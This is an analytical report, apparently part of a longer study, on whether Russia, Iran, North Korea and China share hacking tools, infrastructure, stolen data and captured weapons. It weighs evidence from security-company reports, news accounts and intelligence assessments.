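Withholding the images would also have achieved less because Iran had other sources. Iran had reportedly used a Chinese-built satellite to watch American bases in March, and private Chinese firms published their own analyses of American deployments, according to Business Standard's *Chinese, Russian intelligence shaping Iran war?*. Russia's images probably added coverage and detail to what Iran could get elsewhere.

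Russia's relations with other countries may also discourage it from giving Iran hacking tools. UNN's *Russia is helping Iran in its confrontation with the US and Israel*, summarising Le Monde, says that Moscow limits arms deliveries partly because it needs the weapons in Ukraine and partly out of regard for Israel and the Gulf states. The first reason hardly applies to software, since Russia can share a copy and keep its own, but the second does. If investigators found Russian military malware in a Saudi oil company, Moscow would have to explain it, whereas the wreckage of an Iranian missile doesn't show who supplied the photographs used to aim it.

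Some of the difference may come from what outsiders can detect. Other governments track Russian satellites and can work out when one passes over a base, so they knew what to look for when checking whether Iran had received the pictures. They have no similar way to tell when one intelligence service sends another a file. Iran may therefore have received more help with hacking than the record shows, particularly if the help was advice or ordinary tools that nobody would recognise as Russian.

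## Do North Korea and China share hacking resources with Russia or with each other?

North Korea has sent Russia artillery shells, ballistic missiles and, in 2024, more than 11,000 soldiers, according to the annual threat assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026). That makes it at least as plausible a partner in hacking as Iran. But the only published technical evidence that a Russian and a North Korean group worked together concerns one server, which each may have rented without knowing of the other. Trade with China also helps Russia continue its war, but most of the public evidence about hacking between those two countries is of spying.

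### One server, four days apart

Gamaredon spies mainly on Ukrainian government agencies, and Ukraine's security service has identified several Gamaredon members as FSB officers. Lazarus works for the North Korean government and is best known for stealing cryptocurrency. In 2021 US prosecutors connected three alleged Lazarus members to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency.

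Gen Digital's *Alliances of convenience* (2025) describes how the security company linked Gamaredon and Lazarus. Gen finds Gamaredon's control servers by monitoring channels the group uses on Telegram and Telegraph, a related publishing service. On 24 July 2025, Gen blocked a new server address it had found this way. During a routine check on 28 July, it found the same server offering a disguised copy of InvisibleFerret, a program that researchers attribute to Lazarus. The file's web address had the same structure as those used in Contagious Interview, a Lazarus campaign that infects job seekers' computers through fake recruitment.

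Gen concluded that Lazarus and Gamaredon had probably reused infrastructure, and it had "moderate confidence of operational collaboration". It also said that the address could be a proxy or the endpoint of a VPN, a service that relays many customers' traffic and hides their locations. Gen could not tell whether Lazarus had used a server that Gamaredon controlled or both had used the same rented machine.

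The server was probably rented. CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, lists the block of 256 addresses that contains it under RouterHosting, a commercial host that trades as Cloudzy. In 2023 the security company Halcyon reported that more than two dozen hacking groups had used Cloudzy's servers over several years. They included groups tied to the governments of Russia, North Korea, China, Iran, India, Pakistan and Vietnam, so using the same host does not prove an alliance. According to The Record's *Iranian cloud company accused of hosting cybercriminals, nation-state hackers*, Cloudzy accepted cryptocurrency and let customers stay anonymous. Halcyon believed that the company, which presents itself as American, operated from Tehran.

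North Korean operators were probably customers of the host before July. On 4 June 2025, ThreatFox (2025), a public database of malware servers, recorded a control server for BeaverTail, and CESNET lists that server's address under the same host. BeaverTail is closely related to InvisibleFerret. Gamaredon also rents servers. *State-Sponsored Tactics*, from the threat-tracking company Hunt.io, counted more than 30 Gamaredon servers in about a week, most of them at the large American host DigitalOcean.

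Four days is a short gap, but one customer may simply have rented the address after another. Suppose a host has 10,000 addresses and two unrelated groups each rent 20 of them at random over a few weeks. The chance that they share an address is about 4 per cent, so a match between two particular groups would be fairly surprising. But two dozen groups make 276 pairs, which would produce about 11 matches on average. These numbers are invented, and some of the pairs would be from the same country. Still, a company that tracks many groups will sometimes find a match that is only a coincidence.

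Gen reported no Gamaredon activity on the server after the Lazarus file appeared, no victim that both groups attacked, and no shared code. It suggested that Lazarus's skill at stealing cryptocurrency could help Gamaredon fund or conceal operations, but gave no evidence that this had happened.

Gen inferred collaboration from overlap alone, so its stated "moderate confidence" seems too high. The finding does justify a closer look, and Cloudzy's records might show whether one customer had held the machine throughout. No other company seems to have published evidence for or against the link since. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) covers both groups' activity in the first half of 2026 and does not mention it.

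### North Korean operators on Russian networks

There is better evidence that North Korean hackers reach the internet through Russia. North Korea's national network has only 1,024 internet addresses, far too few for all the hacking that researchers attribute to it. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* identified five ranges of Russian addresses that North Korean operators were using in 2025. The ranges belong to TransTelecom, a Russian telecommunications company that has given North Korea a second connection to the internet since 2017. TransTelecom had assigned them to two organisations in the city of Khabarovsk and in Khasan, a Russian town about a mile from the North Korean border.

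The operators tried to hide these addresses by connecting through a commercial VPN to dozens of rented servers around the world. From there, they contacted software developers on job sites, posed as recruiters, and emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro believes they sometimes forgot to turn on the VPN, which exposed the Russian addresses. It also obtained January 2025 logs from a proxy program on a hacked cloud server. The logs recorded connections through the proxy from a Russian address the company already suspected to cryptocurrency wallets, a freelance job site and the VPN provider's website.

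Trend Micro had "low to medium confidence" that North Korea and "Russian entities" were intentionally cooperating or sharing infrastructure. Such an entity could be a telecommunications company, so any cooperation would not necessarily involve the Russian state.

Hosting is much weaker evidence of shared hacking capability than a shared tool would be. An internet connection lets an operator in Khasan reach a victim, but not break into the victim's network. Russian intelligence doesn't need to share any expertise for the connection to work, and the provider can cut it off at any time. If Russia gave Lazarus an exploit or private malware, it could not take back the knowledge it had passed on. Trend Micro also found concealment methods that anyone could buy, rather than a relay network run by a Russian service.

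The Russian government probably tolerates the arrangement, however. North Korea's use of these networks has been public since Trend Micro's report, and it has not stopped. In 2026 TrendAI, part of the same company and so not an independent source, wrote that North Korea still depended heavily on Russian and Chinese connections and had been using more fixed ranges of Russian addresses since the war in Ukraine began. TransTelecom assigned one range in September 2017, around the time it began connecting North Korea, but three others date from 2023 and 2024. The timing fits a closer political relationship, although North Korea's growing need for connections could also explain the increase.

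Trend Micro found seven instructional videos that North Korean operators did seem to be sharing. They showed viewers how to set up a control server for BeaverTail and how to crack the passwords of cryptocurrency wallets. The text was in English, apparently written by a non-native speaker, and Trend Micro thought the videos were for less skilled accomplices outside the core group. Such basic instructions in English were probably not meant for Russian intelligence officers.

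The company also speculated that North Korean thieves might next pass their access to groups more interested in espionage, because the thieves' targets included energy companies. It did not observe this happening, and those groups could equally be North Korean.

### North Korean workers in China

North Korean operators also work from China. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) says that North Korea is thought to have thousands of remote workers in China, Russia, Vietnam and other nearby countries. They take technology jobs under stolen or invented identities to raise money for the government. Trend Micro's data also suggested that workers were operating from China, Russia and Pakistan. They connected to the same few addresses in North Korea, apparently to report home.

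A large group of North Korean workers could hardly operate in China for years unless the authorities allowed it or ignored it. This suggests tolerance, but it is not enough to show that Chinese intelligence supplies Lazarus. Nobody treats the workers in Pakistan as evidence that Pakistani intelligence does. There seems to be no published case of a Chinese service giving a North Korean group a hacking tool, or the other way round.

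Some of China's reasons for tolerating the workers have little to do with hacking. The U.S. Intelligence Community says China is North Korea's most important trading partner and economic benefactor, and that relations improved in 2025 after cooling over Pyongyang's weapons tests. TrendAI thinks Beijing wants to keep its influence over North Korea and stop it from moving too close to Russia. Expelling workers who earn foreign currency for the regime would make both aims harder to achieve.

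### China spies on Russia

In May 2015 Russia and China signed an information security agreement that became known as a cyber non-aggression pact because each side promised not to attack the other's networks. This is much weaker than an agreement to share hacking tools, and the two countries do not seem to have kept even this promise.

In June 2025 The New York Times reported on an internal FSB planning document. *China-Russia-Ukraine* (Ratzan, 2025), a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the document calls China an "enemy". The document describes Entente-4, a counterintelligence programme that Russia set up to limit Chinese espionage after invading Ukraine. According to the FSB, China was trying harder to recruit officials, experts and businesspeople close to the Kremlin, and hacking groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party had increased their attacks on Russian companies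 and government agencies, seeking military information. The FSB told its officers to collect data on likely targets of Chinese spying who used the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

If the document is genuine, it is strong evidence of what the FSB believed, because Russia did not publish it and had no reason to embarrass China in public. According to International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?*, the newspaper got it from a criminal group called Ares Leaks and said that six Western intelligence agencies had validated it. Nobody has explained how the criminals obtained it. The Western agencies would also welcome a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be. A counterintelligence service that wants a new programme also has reason to stress the threat. The account is still credible, because Russia's war offered China a rare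 chance to learn how Western weapons perform, and Russian agencies held much of that information.

Distrust between Russia and China is much older than the war in Ukraine. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued in *An Uneasy Entente* (2019) that historic distrust, diverging interests and China's growing advantage in power would keep the two from forming a formal alliance, but that they could still coordinate against the United States. They have done so in fields other than hacking. Ratzan reports that Russian drones contain Chinese parts, and that an unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source said Russia planned to train about 600 Chinese military personnel in 2025, partly in countering Western weapons.

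Governments that spy on each other can still share resources. Russia gave Iran satellite images several years after Turla, a Russian hacking group, stole an Iranian group's tools. But a government that expects its partner to hack its ministries has a particular reason not to give that partner a working exploit. The closest publicly known case to a tool shared between Russia and China is probably the Coruna iPhone kit, which more likely spread through resale than as a gift.

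### Groups in the same country share more

Groups that work for the same government share access, malware and servers more often than groups that work for different governments, or at least researchers find far more signs of it. For example, the saboteurs used access from Iran's intelligence ministry to enter networks, and there are other cases in China, Russia, North Korea and India.

In 2025, Trend Micro described an arrangement between two China-aligned espionage groups that it called "Premier Pass". Earth Estries let Earth Naga into networks it had already compromised. The groups shared this access directly, unlike ShadowPad, which spread from a common supplier.

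TrendAI tracks a Russia-aligned group that posed as a Ukrainian border-guard unit to infect the devices of government and defence staff. The group has reportedly passed access on to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya. If the reports are right, Russia, like Iran, has let a group that collects information gain access for one that destroys systems.

Gen describes an Indian case in which one group's malware seems to have delivered another's. On a victim's computer in Pakistan, a program from the group DoNot ran a loader (a program that installs further malware) from another group, SideWinder. Researchers associate both groups with the Indian government. Gen compares the case to an earlier collaboration between Gamaredon and Turla. This is much better evidence of cooperation than a shared server, because unrelated customers of a hosting company do not install each other's software. SideWinder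 could have hacked DoNot, as Turla hacked the Iranians, but that is less likely when both groups work for the same state and have the same targets.

Gen noticed that an address used in Lazarus's fake job interviews later appeared in malware linked to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Taken alone, this match is no stronger than the one between Lazarus and Russia's Gamaredon, since each concerns a single address. Sharing is more plausible here because researchers think Lazarus and Kimsuky both work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which could give them the same servers without an agreement between governments.

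Other overlaps support the North Korean connection. TechRadar's *Lazarus and Kimsuky prove why infrastructure-level analysis is crucial for cybersecurity* describes reused certificates that linked twelve addresses to the same clusters of activity, and identically configured tunnels on servers at different hosts. However, matching certificates can make unrelated groups seem to share infrastructure. Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* traced a set of identical server names to ready-made copies of Windows Server that many hosting customers install. Each copy can come with the same name and certificate details.

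The North Korean groups may also not be clearly separate from one another. TrendAI suggests that cells work independently with the same malware kit and have to fund themselves. If so, much of the apparent sharing between Lazarus and Kimsuky would be the government giving several teams the same tools.

### Lazarus and a ransomware group

In 2026 the South Korean security company AhnLab reported a much closer match between Lazarus and Gunra, a ransomware group that appeared in April 2025. The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers* (2026) summarises AhnLab's findings, which came out alongside a joint warning from four South Korean security and intelligence agencies.

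Both sets of intruders exploited the same flaws in security software that South Koreans need for online banking and government services. They hacked 15 legitimate Korean websites and used them to infect selected visitors. Lazarus installed backdoors for spying in at least 72 organisations in 2026 alone, while Gunra stole and encrypted files and demanded payment. AhnLab found that the two had used the same:

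- names for their malware files, and the same commands to start them;
- tools for gaining greater powers on an infected machine;
- control servers;
- key fingerprint for SSH, a system for logging in to computers remotely;
- way of deleting malware, which was to give each file a random four-character name before wiping it.

This is far stronger than Gen's evidence. Two unrelated groups might rent the same server, and a copied server image might explain a common key, but the groups would be very unlikely to have the same exploits and deletion habits as well. Still, the overlaps do not show that there were two groups. Lazarus operators might have run Gunra themselves, without sharing anything. If TrendAI is right that North Korean cells must finance themselves, a team with access to Korean companies would have an obvious reason to extort some of them.

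AhnLab found "a high likelihood of technical linkage" and said that the groups might be collaborating, sharing infrastructure or trading access, but it did not choose between these explanations. The Record went further in its headline, describing Lazarus as "sharing tools".

Before AhnLab's report, researchers had tentatively placed Gunra in Eastern Europe because its ransomware used code from Conti, an earlier criminal group. Conti's code had leaked, so anyone could have used it. Gunra also began with five South Korean victims, which fits a North Korean connection better, although it later claimed victims around the world. In January 2026 it started offering its ransomware to other criminals as a service, so people with no connection to Lazarus may have carried out some of the later attacks.

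If Gunra is a separate gang, North Korean state hackers would be supplying exploits, tools and access to criminals. Researchers had previously linked these hackers to three established ransomware operations, Play, Qilin and Medusa, but in those cases the criminals supplied the ransomware. Supplying Gunra would be a more substantial transfer to outsiders than anything in the evidence about Iran's proxies, but it would not be evidence of sharing with Russia or China, even if some of the criminals lived there.

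### What US intelligence says about cooperation

US intelligence agencies have become more cautious about describing the four countries as a bloc. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2025) warned in its threat assessment of "growing cooperation between and among these adversaries". A year later it still said that selective cooperation made each of them more dangerous, but it called the relationships "limited and primarily bilateral" and said the idea of "adversary alignment" overstated the depth of their cooperation. The agencies expected the four to look for more opportunities to cooperate, but thought differing interests and fear of confronting the United States directly would limit them.

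The 2026 assessment's section on cyber threats covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea separately and does not mention any hacking cooperation among them. The only helpers it mentions are Iran's proxies and sympathetic hacktivists, whose operations it describes as likely to be less technically advanced. It lists combat experience, equipment and military technology as North Korea's gains from supporting Russia's war.

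The change in wording may partly reflect policy, since the foreword to the 2026 assessment also cautions against treating every foreign problem as a direct threat to the United States. The lack of any mention of shared hacking is weak evidence against it in any case. The passage on cooperation among the four countries mentions trade and military support for Russia's war but omits Russia's targeting help to Iran, which the press had reported before the assessment's information cutoff of 14 March 2026. If the agencies knew that Russia had given North Korea an exploit, they might well have left that out of a public document too.

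## Do states pass on stolen data and captured technology?

No published evidence shows Russia, Iran, North Korea or China giving a hacking tool to another of the four. But a state that won't share its own tools may be more willing to share things it has taken from an enemy, such as personnel files, the names of informants, or missiles left on a battlefield. Sharing these things, or a stolen AI model, would reveal little about the state's own methods because someone else made them.

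A government can give an ally a copy of a stolen database and keep its own, but if it sends away a captured missile, it has one fewer to take apart.

### Did Iran and China compare notes on the CIA?

Around 2010 the CIA used disguised websites to communicate with informants abroad. According to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), which summarises a Yahoo News investigation, Iran used Google to identify the sites and compromised the system between 2009 and 2013. China uncovered a similar system around the same time. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) repeats reports that more than two dozen sources died in China in 2011 and 2012, and that Iran executed some CIA informants and imprisoned others.

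The timing raises the suspicion that one country told the other what to look for, but Axios reported that it was unclear whether the two had collaborated. Iran could easily have explained its search method in a page or two and kept using it. But sharing it would have been risky, because arrests in China could have warned the CIA that its sites were unsafe everywhere.

However, China had other ways to find the informants. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) describes a joint CIA and FBI investigation of the losses there, which identified three possible causes: an agent telling the Chinese about the network, sloppy work by the CIA, and the failure of the communications system. The investigators thought a combination of these was responsible. Axios names Jerry Lee, an alleged double agent, as a possible source of China's knowledge.

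The websites were also easy to find once someone had seen one. Schneier's *Security Vulnerabilities in Covert CIA Websites* describes how Citizen Lab's researchers started from a single site and identified 885 of them using public material, such as old internet scans and archived web pages. The researchers had more than a decade of hindsight, but an intelligence service in 2010 could have questioned captured informants. John Reidy, a contractor, recognised the weakness years before the compromise, but nobody acted on his report (National Security Archive, 2018).

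In June 2019 Ali Shamkhani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had exposed a CIA network "a while ago" and told its allies, which led to the arrest of CIA agents, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says it dismantled one of the most complicated CIA networks* (2019). The quoted statement does not mention China. Shamkhani was speaking days after the United States had accused Iran of attacking two oil tankers, so Iran had a strong motive to advertise a success. AFP's *Iran says it has arrested spies, dismantled new CIA network* reports another Iranian claim, that unnamed "foreign allies" had helped Iran.

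Iran International's *Iran's Intelligence Minister* reports that the minister, Mahmoud Alavi, cited Yahoo News's interviews with American officials when he claimed that Iran had identified 290 CIA spies in several countries. Iran's statements therefore can't be treated as independent confirmation of what Yahoo News found.

An exchange between Iran and China has been inferred from overlap, and the only other support is a vague claim from one interested party. Nobody has reported what either side might have received in return. But they had something to trade. Citizen Lab notes that the compromise reportedly let both countries track CIA activity beyond their own borders, so each could have found informants who mattered more to the other.

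### Two countries searching stolen American files

Bennett and Hennigan (2015), in *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies*, reported in the Los Angeles Times that foreign spy services, especially those of China and Russia, were cross-matching hacked databases to identify American intelligence officers. US officials told them that this had exposed at least one secret network of engineers and scientists who helped American spies. The report is easily mistaken for evidence that China and Russia pooled their stolen data.

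The method works by combining records that reveal little separately. A security clearance application shows that someone does sensitive work, airline records show where that person has travelled, and medical or financial records may show a weakness that a recruiter could use. American officials had seen evidence that China's Ministry of State Security had combined three sets of files:

- clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency;
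- data on 80 million current and former customers and employees of the health insurer Anthem;
- passenger records from United Airlines.

Bennett and Hennigan list Russia's thefts separately. Russian hackers had been in the State Department's unclassified email for months and had stolen customer data from JPMorgan Chase and other financial companies. Each country's data would therefore have made the other's more useful, particularly if China lacked bank records. But the officials did not say the two had exchanged anything. Bennett told PBS News Hour that the governments worked with criminal networks and companies in their own countries, and The Washington Times (2015) also understood the report to mean that each was searching the data by itself.

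The Anthem records had never appeared for sale, which officials took as a sign that a government controlled them. This suggests that China kept the data to itself, but it doesn't rule out sharing, because a private copy for Moscow would not have appeared on a criminal market either. It does show that a state can hold a very valuable stolen database for months without letting it leak.

The evidence that China used the data is fairly good. Most of the officials cited were anonymous, but William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, answered "Absolutely" when reporters asked whether adversaries had used such information against American operatives. There is no evidence of a transfer between China and Russia.

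Israel, by contrast, announced that it had shared stolen files. In early 2018 its agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu revealed the theft that April and said Israel had shared the material with the United States and would also give it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Israel lost nothing by letting others read the files, and it wanted publicity because it hoped to gain support for its campaign against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A state that gives an ally stolen files for use in spying has reason to keep the transfer secret.

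### Missiles from Ukraine and a drone from 2011

Russia has reportedly given Iran Western weapons that its troops captured in Ukraine. In March 2023, four sources told CNN that Western officials had seen several instances of Russian forces seizing shoulder-fired weapons, including Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles (Bertrand, *Russia has been sending some US-provided weapons captured in Ukraine to Iran*). They said that in many of those cases Russia had flown the equipment to Iran, where the United States believed engineers would try to copy it.

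Russia gave up each missile it sent, but it could examine the missile first and probably had others of the same type. The sources said Russia expected the deliveries to encourage Iran to keep supporting its war in Ukraine, for which Iran had already supplied hundreds of drones as well as artillery and tank rounds. No one has described a bargain over hacking tools this clearly, although the sources described what Russia hoped for rather than agreed terms.

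Bertrand's sources were anonymous, and the article includes no photograph or serial number of a weapon in Iran. But the claim was awkward for the US government, because officials were assuring Congress at the time that little of the equipment sent to Ukraine was being diverted. Iran's mission to the United Nations responded that Iran was neutral in the war, which did not address the claim. The article is therefore stronger evidence than a claim from one interested source, but weaker than an official assessment with a stated level of confidence. US officials did not think the transfers were widespread or systematic.

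A captured missile is useful to its recipient mainly as a model to copy, and copying it takes engineers, materials and a factory. Bertrand said it was unclear whether Iran had managed to copy any weapon from Ukraine, but it has copied other American equipment. In the 1970s Iran reverse-engineered the TOW anti-tank missile to make the Toophan. Jonathan Lord of the Center for a New American Security told CNN that Iran had since supplied the Toophan to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

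In 2011 Iran intercepted an American surveillance drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel. It used what it learned to build a new drone, one of which entered Israeli airspace in 2018 and was shot down. This case shows that Iran can exploit a captured aircraft, but Bertrand reports no transfer of the Sentinel or its design to another country.

### From Russia through Iran to its proxies

Joja (2026), in *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran*, a memo for the Middle East Institute in Washington, writes that Russia delivered advanced components for fibre-optic drones to Iran, and that Iran passed the technology on to its proxies in the Middle East. A thin cable connects such a drone to its operator, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. Joja mentions the transfer to proxies in only one clause and does not name a recipient or describe a shipment.

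There is good evidence that Russia sent Iran drones in 2026. Judah, Foy and colleagues (2026), in *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says*, reported on 25 March that a shipment was nearly complete. They did not know the type but thought it was probably the Geran-2, Russia's improved version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Two days later, American and European officials told the Associated Press that the shipment included upgraded versions of technology that Iran had first given Russia, according to Iran International's *Russia sending upgraded drones to Iran* (2026). In April, Berman (2026) told the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, that Russia had supplied upgraded Shahed components. If these accounts are right, Iran shared a design with Russia, which improved it in Ukraine and then sent the improvements to Iran.

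None of those three accounts mentions fibre-optic drones. The evidence for these comes largely from a ten-page proposal that The Economist obtained and attributed to Russian military intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Russia’s Secret Playbook for Iran* (2026) says the proposal was meant to counter a feared American ground operation in the Gulf. Russia would have supplied Iran with 5,000 fibre-optic drones, some longer-range satellite-guided drones, and training. But Kyiv Post's *Russia Planned to Supply Iran With Thousands of Drones* says it is unclear whether Russia carried out the plan.

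Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic drone attack in late March, and such attacks had killed at least one Israeli soldier by the end of April. But Israeli officials do not trace the drones to Russia. One told the Associated Press that Israel believed Hezbollah made them locally from an off-the-shelf drone, a small amount of explosive and cable that anyone could buy (Los Angeles Times, *Hezbollah adopts a new weapon*, 2026). Another Israeli military source said the group imported civilian drones from China or Iran and attached explosives to them (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection*, 2026). The two accounts differ on how much Hezbollah makes itself, but in both it could build the drones without Russian components.

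The dates also make a recent Russian delivery an unlikely source. Russia was still completing its shipment to Iran when Hezbollah's first video appeared, and the fall of the Assad government had disrupted the group's supply line through Syria. Parts from that shipment would have had to cross the region and end up in working drones within days. An earlier delivery is possible, but nobody has described one.

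Analysts in Defense News' *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026) suggest that Iran may instead have passed some Russian expertise to Hezbollah. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, thought Russian forces had probably trained Iranians to use certain types, but he also said that Hezbollah was learning by itself. Footage from Ukraine is freely available, and a military expert close to Hezbollah put the cost of each drone at $300 to $400, so the group may have needed little help.

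### The drone that hit Akrotiri

Wreckage from one drone may be better evidence of a two-step transfer. The drone struck the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus on 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began. The British newspaper The Times reported that the remains contained a Kometa-B, a Russian navigation system, according to Ivanyshyn's *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*. Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's most senior military officer, said an "Iranian-aligned group" had launched the drone from Lebanon.

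The Kometa-B protects a drone's navigation against jamming. According to Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026), Ukrainian air defences first encountered it in Russian drones in December 2025. If The Times is right, this fairly new part passed from Russia through Iran to an armed group within about three months. Russia must also have supplied it before the war, so it cannot have come from Russia's later shipments.

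The British government was more cautious. On 9 March, Healey told Parliament as defence secretary that a government laboratory was analysing the fragments for foreign military hardware, and that the drone had come from "Lebanon or Iraq" (*Middle East Update Oral Statement*). Three days later he suggested that President Putin's "hidden hand" might be behind some of Iran's tactics, but said officials were still looking for Russian parts (Free Malaysia Today, *UK defence minister suggests Putin’s ‘hidden hand’ behind Iran’s tactics*, 2026). The laboratory has not yet confirmed what it found, so the newspaper's claim about the Kometa-B remains unconfirmed.

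Even a confirmed Kometa-B would leave some doubt about whether Russia supplied the part to Iran and whether Iran passed the drone to a proxy. Iran could have bought the part through a middleman without the Russian government's approval, and Iranian officers in Lebanon or Iraq could have launched the drone themselves. If a proxy did fire it, Iran would have given that group one finished weapon without teaching it how to build the navigation system, and Russia would still have the design and the factory.

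### Does stolen material travel more readily than tools?

The table compares the reported transfers.

| What may have passed | From and to | Did the giver keep it? | What the giver got or wanted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to find the CIA's websites | Between Iran and China | Yes | Unknown | Overlap; Iranian claims about unnamed allies |
| Hacked US databases | Between China and Russia | Yes | Nothing reported | None for an exchange |
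| Iran's nuclear archive | Israel to the United States and others | Yes | Support against the nuclear deal | Public admission |
| Javelin and Stinger missiles | Russia to Iran | No | Iran's support in Ukraine | Four anonymous sources |
| Fibre-optic drone technology | Russia to Iran to its proxies | The design, but not the parts | Unknown | A Russian plan for the first step; a think tank's statement for the second |
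| Kometa-B navigation system | Russia to Iran to an armed group | The design, but not the part | Unknown | Newspaper report about wreckage |

States seem to pass on captured weapons somewhat more readily than hacking tools. The evidence that Russia sent Iran captured Javelins and Stingers is better than the evidence that it sent phone-hacking software, a transfer that The Wall Street Journal's sources called only likely. The evidence that Russia shared satellite images of American bases is better still, but Russia collected those images itself.

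The firm cases of sharing stolen data involve the United States and Israel. Israel gave the United States Iran's nuclear archive, and the NSA shares raw intercepts with Israel. There is no more proof that Russia, China, Iran or North Korea have given one another stolen databases than that they have given one another hacking tools. The claim that Handala gave stolen files to MrHex rests on the word of someone selling data. Although files are easy to copy, there is no visible trade in stolen files among these four governments, even where each had something the other could use, as China and Russia did in 2015.

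Six cases are too few to measure how often states share, and they are not a random sample. Reporters and analysts wrote about most of them because they suspected cooperation. Nobody has counted the stolen databases that governments kept to themselves, so the proportion passed on is unknown. The difference between weapons and data may also exist partly because laboratories can examine fragments of a drone, while a copied file leaves no such evidence for outsiders to find.

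## Why do states share some capabilities and withhold others?

Russia seems to have given Iran satellite images and captured missiles more readily than hacking tools. Part of this difference may only reflect what outsiders can detect, but some capabilities are also riskier for a government to give away than others.

### What the giver gains and risks

A partner may give money, weapons or political support in exchange for help. It may also provide similar help in return, as Israel did when it gave the NSA access to targets the agency found hard to reach. Sometimes a state may want nothing in return because the partner will use the help against an enemy they share. That seems the most likely reason Russia shared its images.

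Against these gains, the giver has to weigh five risks:

- Investigators who catch the partner may discover the giver's methods, or its part in the operation.
- The partner may attack targets that the giver would have left alone, or sell what it received.
- The victim may retaliate against the giver.
- The giver is no longer the only holder, so it loses any advantage that came from that.
- The partner, or someone who steals from it, may use the capability against the giver.

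The last risk varies widely between countries. The Wilson Center's *How States Drive the Diffusion of Cyber Capabilities* advises a state that depends heavily on computers to prefer operations whose methods are unlikely to spread to its adversaries. By the same reasoning, North Korea, with its tiny national network, has less to fear from a tool that spreads than the United States does.

What a state gains by sharing or withholding an exploit depends partly on whether its partner could get into the target without it. Lewis points out that hackers also get in through badly configured systems, deceptive emails and the networks of a target's suppliers, so the lack of a zero-day may not delay a determined state. When a target is easy to enter in these ways, sharing an exploit earns little gratitude and withholding it prevents little harm.

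### Why Smeets expects training rather than exploits

Arms exporters usually sell finished weapons and keep back the knowledge needed to design better ones. The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons* explains why states should do the opposite with hacking, sharing knowledge but keeping back finished exploits. A country that sells fighter jets can still fly its own. An exploit is easy to copy, but each use gives defenders another chance to find it and issue a patch that stops every copy from working. Economists call such a good "rivalrous", because one person's use leaves less for others.

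Training a partner does not use up a state's own exploits in this way. For example, a state can teach a partner's analysts fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of automatically generated input to find flaws. The partner can then find its own exploits while the teacher's remain secret.

In his *Security Studies* article, Smeets applies this reasoning to the five parts of a hacking capability. He sees little incentive for states to share exploits or tools, because these are short-lived and sharing them could help others track the giver's operations. If states help each other at all, he expects them to provide expertise, infrastructure and organisation.

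Smeets also argues that states have more reason to share the means of spying than the means of causing damage. The National Interest gives three reasons. Destructive attacks are more likely to attract investigators, who may find the exploit. Allies that spy on the same computer have reason to coordinate, since two pieces of malware are easier to notice than one. And a state that supplies spying software may be able to collect some of what the recipient collects.

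A state may withhold customised malware because, if a partner uses it, the victim may blame the state that supplied it. Sometimes, though, the supplier may welcome the confusion, because a victim that is unsure who attacked it will find it harder to retaliate.

NATO can benefit from its members' exploits without asking for copies. Members can offer the alliance what it calls "sovereign cyber effects". A member tells NATO what result it can achieve, but keeps the method secret and carries out the operation itself. At least nine members had signed up when The National Interest reported on the arrangement. Russia could help Iran in the same way, by breaking into a network on Iran's behalf. Iran would get the result it wanted, and investigators would see only a Russian operation.

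Smeets's case for training is weaker if the partner might become an enemy. DeSombre and colleagues warn that recipients keep the skills they learn and can adapt or extend what they were given. The Emirati agency that Americans helped build later spied on US citizens. If an exploit gets into the wrong hands, the software maker can patch the flaw, but a trained analyst can still find new ones. Training may therefore harm the giver less at first but more later. The National Interest accepts part of this objection, since it expects advanced powers to train only governments they trust.

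### How a second user shortens an exploit's life

Smeets argued in an earlier article, *A Matter of Time*, that hacking weapons differ from other weapons in how quickly they lose the ability to cause harm, and that this changes the incentives to cooperate. An exploit's life depends partly on how people use it, because visible damage, many targets and technically skilled victims all make discovery more likely.

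Sharing an exploit with an ally can shorten its useful life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's use of an exploit carries a constant 10 per cent risk of discovery each month. The exploit then lasts an average of 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 months. If the state gives a copy to an ally whose use carries an equal and independent risk, the combined monthly risk rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the average life falls to 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3 months.

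This treats the risk as continuous. If defenders check only once a month, the chance that both users escape notice at each check is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and the exploit lasts about 5.3 months on average. The chance that it still works after a year falls from 28 per cent with one user to 8 per cent with two.

How an ally uses an exploit matters as much as how friendly it is. A careless ally with a 30 per cent monthly risk of exposure would cut the exploit's average life to two and a half months, while one that attacked a few poorly defended targets at a 2 per cent risk would leave more than eight months. The giver can't easily tell how careful an ally will be until it has handed over the exploit.

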